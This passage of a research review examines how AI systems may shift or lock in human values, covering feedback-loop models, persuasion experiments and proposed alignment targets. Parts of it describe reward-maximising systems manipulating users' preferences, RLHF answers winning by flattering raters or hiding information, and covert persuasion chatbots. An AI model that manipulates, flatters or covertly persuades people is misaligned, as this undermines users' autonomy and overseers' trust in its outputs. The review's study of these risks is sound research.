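The paper also assumes that the assistant can draw only on the user's past. It proves that, when circumstances change steadily, any fixed amount of influence from such an assistant leaves users worse off than a smaller amount would. But an assistant could also know, for example, that the population is ageing and what that means for families. Suppose its estimate moves towards E as fast as it moves towards V. When a is 0.4, the user's lag is then 0.024, which is shorter than with no AI influence. The proof is therefore an argument against influence based only on the user's past. An assistant that anticipated changes would need to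 know which ones were improvements, and it would mislead its user if it was wrong.

The model also keeps the same people throughout, so Tomašev and colleagues consider it reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation. As young adults replace older ones, the young adults' assistants have no decades-old estimates to hold them to.

### What makes users alike

Groups in different circumstances may need different values, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that such groups could converge on a compromise that suits none of them. But in the case they analyse, where circumstances stay the same, the assistants do not cause this convergence. Each assistant's estimate eventually comes to match its user's values, so M − V is zero and the assistant has no effect, however large a is.

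The convergence comes from people influencing one another. Suppose the best value is 1 for one group and −1 for another, and that social influence between the groups pulls each as strongly as experience does. The groups settle at 1/3 and −1/3. If social influence is much stronger, both end up near 0.

Assistants can make people alike if the assistants have something in common. Suppose a developer gives them all a fixed set of values, represented here by 0, and each assistant's estimate moves towards 0 as fast as it moves towards its user's value. The estimate then never reaches the user's value, so the assistant keeps pulling the user towards 0. When a is 0.1, the groups settle at 0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet. If assistants learn from one another as fast as from their users, the groups settle at about 0.43 and −0.43. A written constitution could have this effect if it gave one answer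 to every contested question, but the effect would be weaker if it required assistants to help users reason for themselves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When an AI system learns an opinion from someone and repeats it back to them, that person gains no new evidence but may feel more certain. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this mistake in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

In this model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. Everyone keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate and reports the result to the AI, which pools the reports and sends everyone a new estimate. The people and the AI treat what they receive from each other as independent evidence, although the AI's estimates reflect people's earlier reports and those reports reflect the AI's earlier estimates.

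Trust determines how much of the evidence behind a report the listener accepts. A trust of 1 means accepting all of it, and a trust of 0.1 means accepting a tenth. The outcome depends on whether this product is above or below 1:

(N − 1) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI)

Suppose there are 100 people and both kinds of trust are 0.095, so the number of people times the two trust values is about 0.9. When one person takes a measurement, the AI counts it as 0.095 of a measurement and passes it on. Each of the 100 people then adds about 0.009 of a measurement, which makes 0.9 in total. The next round adds about 0.8, and each later round adds less than the one before. Together the rounds add about nine measurements, but because they shrink, new evidence can still correct an error.

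If both kinds of trust are 0.105, the product is about 1.1 and each echo is larger than the last. After 50 trips round the loop, the latest echo of the first measurement has more than 100 times the weight of a new measurement, so new evidence has almost no effect.

Qiu and colleagues prove that combined beliefs converge on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and that they have zero probability of doing so if the product is greater than 1. The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, but the proof concerns their combined beliefs. A private estimate is the average of one person's own measurements, so it approaches the truth however much people trust the AI. A learner could therefore find the truth even in a population whose beliefs have locked in, by asking people what they had observed themselves instead of what they now believed.

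Although the probability of reaching the truth exactly is zero, the final belief can still be very close to it, because it is an average of many early measurements whose errors largely cancel out. In the example with trust of 0.105, if only the people take measurements, the final error is typically less than 2 per cent of the error in a single measurement. The loop does more damage if the early measurements share an error that later ones would have corrected, or if the right answer changes, because by then people are too confident to notice. If a question about values has no right answer, early opinions can still determine the outcome, as early draws do in Pólya's urn.

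Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since in a group of 100 people, the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI only have to exceed 0.1. But they note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group gets larger. If the AI gave all 100 people together only as much weight as one fully trusted person, its trust in each would be 0.01. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

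### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 agents and an authority. The agents discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, they consulted the authority, which had access to the group's beliefs, and then revised their own. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion.

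The agents' instructions may explain part of this result. The agents were told that the authority had expertise, forbidden to call the issue complex, and asked for an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, so they were unlikely to settle in the middle. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that current language models behave inconsistently and show biases when they are used to represent people in social simulations.

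To look for a feedback loop among real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general subjects at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and scores how distantly related they are. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if the smallest branch containing both concepts is typically the whole tree, 0.5 if it typically has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if the two concepts are identical. Most of the analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

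If AI systems and their users form a loop that narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. The trend should also turn downwards when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. Tests of these predictions gave mixed results.

- Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo.
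- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three changes of version that the researchers could test. Other measures gave less consistent results, and one of them pointed to a rise at one of the changes, though this could have been due to chance.
- Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after a change of version, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

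Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They also did not show that the new versions had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, and without that step the process is not a loop.

The score measures the diversity of concepts, which is not the same as the diversity of values. Someone who asks about abortion and taxes mentions the same concepts whichever side they take. The score could therefore move in the opposite direction from the diversity of people's opinions.

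### How far AI systems move people's opinions

Experiments can measure AI influence directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good as people who wrote alone. In a survey straight afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

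The effect was about half a standard deviation on the posts but only about a fifth of one on the survey answers. A system that learned from the posts would therefore misjudge people's views more than a system that learned from the survey, and developers train language models on text like these posts. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced.

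*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. It also raises the concern that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population.

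Conversations designed to persuade can have larger effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. They also cite a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was debating.

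Most of this work concerns facts and policies, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgements. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later.

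Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the changes after the day of the conversation were not statistically significant. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation, but a larger study that chose at random which way the chatbot argued would be more convincing.

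### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject that people discussed or wrote about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of these had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

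The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot seldom made its hidden arguments. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. The arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. Participants who used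 the persuasive version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

We can use these figures to estimate how much the results of Tomašev and colleagues' model depend on the strength of AI influence. Suppose the chatbot's position was two points away from the user's on the five-point scale. The hidden arguments moved people by 0.05 points in eight weeks, or about 0.3 per cent of that distance per week. If an assistant pulled its user towards past values this weakly, and updated its estimate by 10 per cent a week, the user's lag would be only about 3 per cent longer. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, and if an assistant pulled that hard every week, the lag would be about three and a half times as long.

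An assistant that draws people back towards their earlier views may also meet less resistance than one that argues against those views. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant probably shared their opinion. Velez and colleagues tested only arguments against participants' views, so they may have underestimated how strongly assistants can reinforce existing views.

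### Conventions among AI agents

AI systems can also influence one another. In a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues, language models played the naming game with a short list of words to choose from. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* reports that the agents came to agree on a single word, just as people did in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment. Sometimes they agreed on a word that an agent choosing alone was unlikely to pick. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, which also describes the study, adds that a committed minority of agents could tip the population to a different convention.

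Testing the agents one at a time would therefore not have shown a developer what they would do as a group. A word in a game has no moral importance, but agents that negotiate or share work for their users could develop conventions about things like how much to disclose or when to give way. A system that learned from records of these dealings might mistake such a convention for something the users wanted. The doubts about using language models to simulate people matter less here, because the question is how the agents themselves behave.

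### From a shifted opinion to lock-in

A change of opinion becomes lock-in only if something keeps it in place. Some effects of AI persuasion last for weeks or months, but they can also fade. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a conversation about social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.101 remained. If the effect kept fading at that rate, it would fall below 0.01 in about four months. Repeating the conversation every three weeks, with the same effect each time, would build up a shift of at most about 0.42 standard deviations, which would also fade once the conversations stopped.

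A feedback loop could keep the shift going, because the AI system would learn the changed opinion and repeat it. The trials of political and moral persuasion did not include this step, since the researchers told the AI systems what to argue. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to testing this loop. Their participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and a slight bias in their early answers disappeared with practice. They then saw the answers of an AI system that had learned a bias from human judgements. They changed about 33 per cent of their answers when it disagreed with them and almost none when it agreed, and their own judgements became more biased. The experiment shows that a bias can pass from people to an AI system and back, but not that it would survive many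 rounds. Judging faces is also very different from holding a moral view.

Trust could strengthen a loop over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found that people came to see a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over repeated sessions, whichever version they used. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI system were more likely to choose one over a human the next time, though the researchers asked immediately afterwards. In Qiu and colleagues' model, growing trust could push a population over the threshold. But people may trust an assistant less if they notice it is trying to persuade them, as some of Velez's participants did.

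The trials provide little evidence about people who grow up with AI assistants, because Jakesch and colleagues and Velez and colleagues studied only adults. Adults' opinions on most subjects tend to return to a settled baseline. If assistants influence children or teenagers more, the assistants could help set that baseline, and the effect on a society's values would appear only as those young people replaced older generations.

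The two models also differ on whether people keep responding to new evidence. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, experience closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the best value at every step, so a user always recovers if circumstances stop changing. In Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence can grow until new evidence hardly matters. The trials measured how far opinions moved, but not whether people became harder to persuade afterwards.

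Answering that question would take longer than controlled studies of repeated AI use typically last, which is only weeks according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026). Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes what a chatbot tells randomly chosen users. Researchers could use one to give some people an assistant that learns from them and others an assistant that does not. Months later, they could show both groups the same new evidence. If the people whose assistants had learned from them revised their opinions less, that would be a sign of lock-in, even if both groups held the same opinions before seeing the evidence.

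## Other targets for value learning and what they assume

When an assistant learns from its user's present choices, part of what it learns is its own influence on those choices. Researchers have proposed other targets, including the preferences a person had earlier or will have later, the direction in which values are moving, what people would want on reflection, and norms they could agree on. Each proposal makes its own assumptions about how values change.

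### Which version of a person should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of an AI system that acts step by step to earn rewards. They write the reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the present situation, a is the AI's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The new symbol, θ, stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

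In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one 100. His total score is −100 after one theory, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximises this total and looks at least three steps ahead will convert Bob, although he did not want it to.

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if a lasting change in someone's preferences raises the average reward, a system that optimises over a long enough horizon will cause that change. A change that loses 1,000 clicks at first and then gains one a day makes up the loss after 1,000 days. But a shorter horizon favours clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's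 trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

RLHF for chatbots is more like asking people afterwards, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore win by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Sticking to a person's initial preferences can entrench beliefs the person already holds, although it seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him more and will try to restore his belief if he starts to doubt. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want the same thing. This approach can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it.

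Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences the AI serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Their preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or make the person's later self miserable |
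| Those they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| Those at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Those at each moment, but the AI looks only one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set is correct |
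| Every set the AI could bring about, each with a veto | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

Under the veto, which is one of their own proposals, the AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider the plan at least as good as having no AI. An AI French tutor would pass if its pupil approved of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the two versions of him want opposite things.

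The mathematics alone cannot distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. If the AI could get Bob to exercise, which he dreads but would come to love, many people would want it to do so, even though the scores might be exactly the same as for the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues allow values to change during learning and treat the AI as one of the influences that change them. But several of their notions of alignment compare the AI's effects with what would have happened without it. Using this as a standard gives special status to the influence of neighbours, employers and advertisers, which can also produce arbitrary results. And once nearly everyone has an assistant, it will be hard to find out how people's values develop without one.

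### An assistant that loosens its hold

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a smaller change. The assistant would still learn its user's present values, but would pull the user towards its estimate less strongly when the user needed to adapt. In their model, where assistants make users lag behind changing circumstances, AI influence would follow the rule

change in a = −ηa(V − E)² + κ(a₀ − a)

Here V is the user's value, E is the value that would serve the user best, and a₀ is the normal level of influence. The first term weakens the assistant's influence when the user is far from E, and the second restores it. The constants η and κ set how fast each happens.

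With the settings used earlier, a fixed influence of 0.4 leaves the user 0.20 behind. If 0.4 is only the normal level and η is 100 times κ, influence settles at about 0.18 and the lag falls to about 0.11.

After a sudden change in circumstances, the rule lets the user adapt, but the assistant's estimate can stay close to the old values. Once the assistant's influence recovers, it pulls the user back toward them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also make the assistant learn faster while the user is far from E, which largely prevented this in their simulation. They warn that very rapid adjustment could make values swing back and forth.

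The rule is difficult to apply because it requires the assistant to know E. The gap between the assistant's estimate and its user's values doesn't help it work out E, because that gap stays the same however far behind the user is. An assistant that did know E could simply explain to the user what had changed.

The assistant could instead reduce its influence on its user whenever the user's values began to change quickly. That would not require knowing E, but the assistant would also reduce its influence when a cult was recruiting the user. Updating faster has the same drawback, since it keeps the assistant's values closer to the user's whether the user's values are getting better or worse.

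### Learning where values are heading

A system could also try to anticipate changes in values. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each century. These models stand in for the people of their time. They measured the models' values with 5,104 questions, many of them about moral dilemmas.

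An AI system then learns from preference data from each century's model, in chronological order. One test measures how well the system keeps up with the current century's values, and another measures how close it comes to those of later centuries. In a third test, the system's output also helps train the models that represent people, so the system and those models influence each other.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that followed the latest preferences with systems that extrapolated from past ones. For example, if the share of people who prefer one answer to another rises from 40 to 55 per cent in one period, a straight-line forecast for the next is 70 per cent.

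When the researchers used RLHF, the best extrapolating system scored 29.5 on predicting later values and the best following system scored 23.3. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, following did slightly better, scoring 31.7 against 31.3. The researchers describe these results as exploratory. The models that stood in for historical people were versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and the researchers acknowledge that these models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

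The tests treat resemblance to later centuries as progress. Qiu and colleagues chose this measure to avoid assuming which direction was better, but it counts any lasting change as an improvement. If slavery had spread instead of ending, a system that predicted this would have scored well.

Trends can also reverse. Religious themes in the collected texts were most prominent in the sixteenth century and declined sharply after the seventeenth, so a forecast made in 1600 by extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

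A forecaster may do better by understanding why values change. The finding that arguments about harm and fairness tend to win on many issues helps more with this than a trend line does. Nine centuries of almost entirely English text also record only one history, so they cannot show which changes would have happened anyway. If millions of people take advice from a system that already holds the values it predicts, the forecast may help bring about those values.

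### What people would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without giving him what he wants.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would have to predict this, and Yudkowsky gives three reasons for it to be cautious about a prediction: the result may be uncertain ("spread"), a person's wishes may contradict one another ("muddle"), or the result may be hard to explain to the person as they are today ("distance").

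The AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and where predictions diverged, it would leave people's options open.

This offers a way to deal with accidents of history. In the experiment on political opinions, the parties swapped sides between worlds on most statements. An AI that simulated many such worlds would find that neither party had a stable position on those statements, and could leave them undecided. But every simulation would start from people alive today, so agreement between simulations could still come from a history those people share.

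The result also depends on how people influence one another as they reflect. Ann, Ben and Cara, the siblings who averaged their views on giving to charity, settled on two thirds because Ann had the most influence. An AI that predicted their discussion would reproduce her influence along with their reasons. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes determine which social influences to include, but earlier influences have partly shaped those wishes.

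In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation can provide an authoritative standard of value, and raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". Suppose a woman is unsure whether to eat meat. A year of reading philosophy would turn her against it, and a year of working on a farm would reconcile her to it. Both would leave her better informed, so "what she would want if she knew more" has no single answer. She could ask which year her ideal self would choose, but she would first have to know which self was ideal. And if she only tries to predict what a future self would think, she may be avoiding a decision she has to make herself.

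These problems matter less for small corrections. Almost anyone would agree that Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky advises people helping a friend to stay within what the friend would readily accept. He noted that his text had gone out of date within two days, though he thought it was still roughly right.

### Norms that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. A tutoring system would have to behave as a good tutor should, even if its pupil wanted it to write their essays. People who disagree about religion or politics might still agree on what a tutor should do, so nobody would have to combine all their values into one score.

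This also weakens the loop between an assistant and its user, because changing a pupil's mind would not change the tutor's standards. The loop could return if AI systems influenced the people who negotiate the standards.

Standards could also vary from place to place. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that developers could write constitutions with different principles for different contexts. They cite Leibo and colleagues, who study what makes behaviour appropriate to its setting and argued in 2025 that AI systems should accommodate communities with their own coherent norms.

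An obvious objection to learning norms is that a system would learn the bad ones too. A matchmaking system that followed local norms in China in 1850 would have turned away girls whose feet were not bound. An assistant that followed the etiquette of nineteenth-century Paris would have helped to arrange duels.

Requiring the agreement of everyone affected offers some protection, since in the case of foot-binding it would include the girls. But existing norms often determine who has a say, and the society that bound girls' feet did not ask them. The agreement also depends on bargaining power. In the model of landlords and tenants, the unequal contract lasted because the tenants were numerous and could not act together, and a negotiation between the two groups might confirm it. Animals and future generations cannot negotiate at all.

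Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a response that draws on contractualism, which looks for principles that people with different aims could reasonably accept. This makes it easier to reject foot binding, but it changes what the system has to learn. Present behaviour can show which norms people follow, but working out which norms they could reasonably accept requires a view about what is reasonable.

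### Looking for values in human evolution

If the problem with norms is that they vary with local history, a learner might instead look for values that humans share because of evolution. The online forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as a social species.

Evolved intuitions would not rank every outcome. They clearly oppose killing everybody, but they do not settle how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion. According to the post, many different reward functions would therefore probably be compatible with them, and evolutionary psychology is still far from able to supply the details.

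Some evolved preferences no longer suit people's circumstances. A taste for sugar and fat helped people when both were scarce, but now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. For serious cases like this, the post falls back on something close to Yudkowsky's proposal. A commenter objects that evolved values also include loyalty to one's tribe, whereas concern for all humans developed late. A learner that followed this definition might therefore discard some of the values its designers most wanted to keep.

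### Does a value's origin count against it?

Many philosophers see the evolutionary origin of values as a reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose Mia believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. She has lost her reason for the belief but has not learned that it is false, and one species does grow wild there.

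Sharon Street made a similar argument about values in 2006. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, and it favoured whatever helped them reproduce. According to Dale and Saad, Street sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped people reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if their values matched those truths. The same argument could apply to a value that spread because it was easy to remember or because prestigious people held it.

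Some philosophers, including Guy Kahane and Selim Berker, object that such arguments would undermine too many other beliefs. David Enoch argues that a third factor could explain the match between values and truth. Selection favours creatures that value survival, so if survival is generally good, selection pushes their values towards the truth even if they cannot detect it. But this assumes that survival is good, and people's confidence in that also has an evolutionary origin.

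Street concludes that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. The Japanese custom of taking off one's shoes indoors could have been different, but that doesn't make it wrong. On this view, people with a different history might have had different values without being mistaken. A particular value could still be mistaken if its holders would give it up after learning where it came from.

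Whether the popularity of a moral view is evidence for it depends on how much more likely people are to adopt the view if it is right. Assuming that there is a fact about this, Bayes' rule gives

odds that it is right, given that people hold it = prior odds × P(people hold it | right) / P(people hold it | wrong)

If a view would catch on in 30 per cent of possible histories whether or not it was right, its popularity doesn't change the odds that it is right. But if it would catch on in 30 per cent of histories when right and 10 per cent when wrong, its popularity triples those odds, even though it would not have caught on in most histories. The belief that bacteria exist is contingent in this sense, because it depended on somebody inventing the microscope.

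A contingent origin can therefore remove one reason for trusting a value, but it does not show that the value is wrong. Confidence in the value should then depend on the other reasons for it. Leaving manioc to stand for two days is still a good idea even if the first cook to do so had forgotten about it, because people can measure the drop in cyanide. But the value a serf has learned to place on obeying the local lord may have little support apart from the upbringing that produced it.

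Debunking arguments could also affect an AI system directly. Dale and Saad expect highly capable systems to encounter them, whichever target their developers choose. A system that has rightly learned to reject prejudice with tribal origins might wrongly reject the importance of friends and family too. They think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little than too much, because people can often correct an overcautious system later but may not survive a powerful one that has abandoned a vital value.

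Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. To test it, developers could give the members fabricated evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad, and have them vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the parliament required unanimity, one vote against killing would be enough to pass the test. They accept that the approach is less suitable where inaction is dangerous, as in motorway driving. Inaction on moral questions can be harmful too, because the victims of an unjust practice continue to suffer while the parliament cannot agree to end it.
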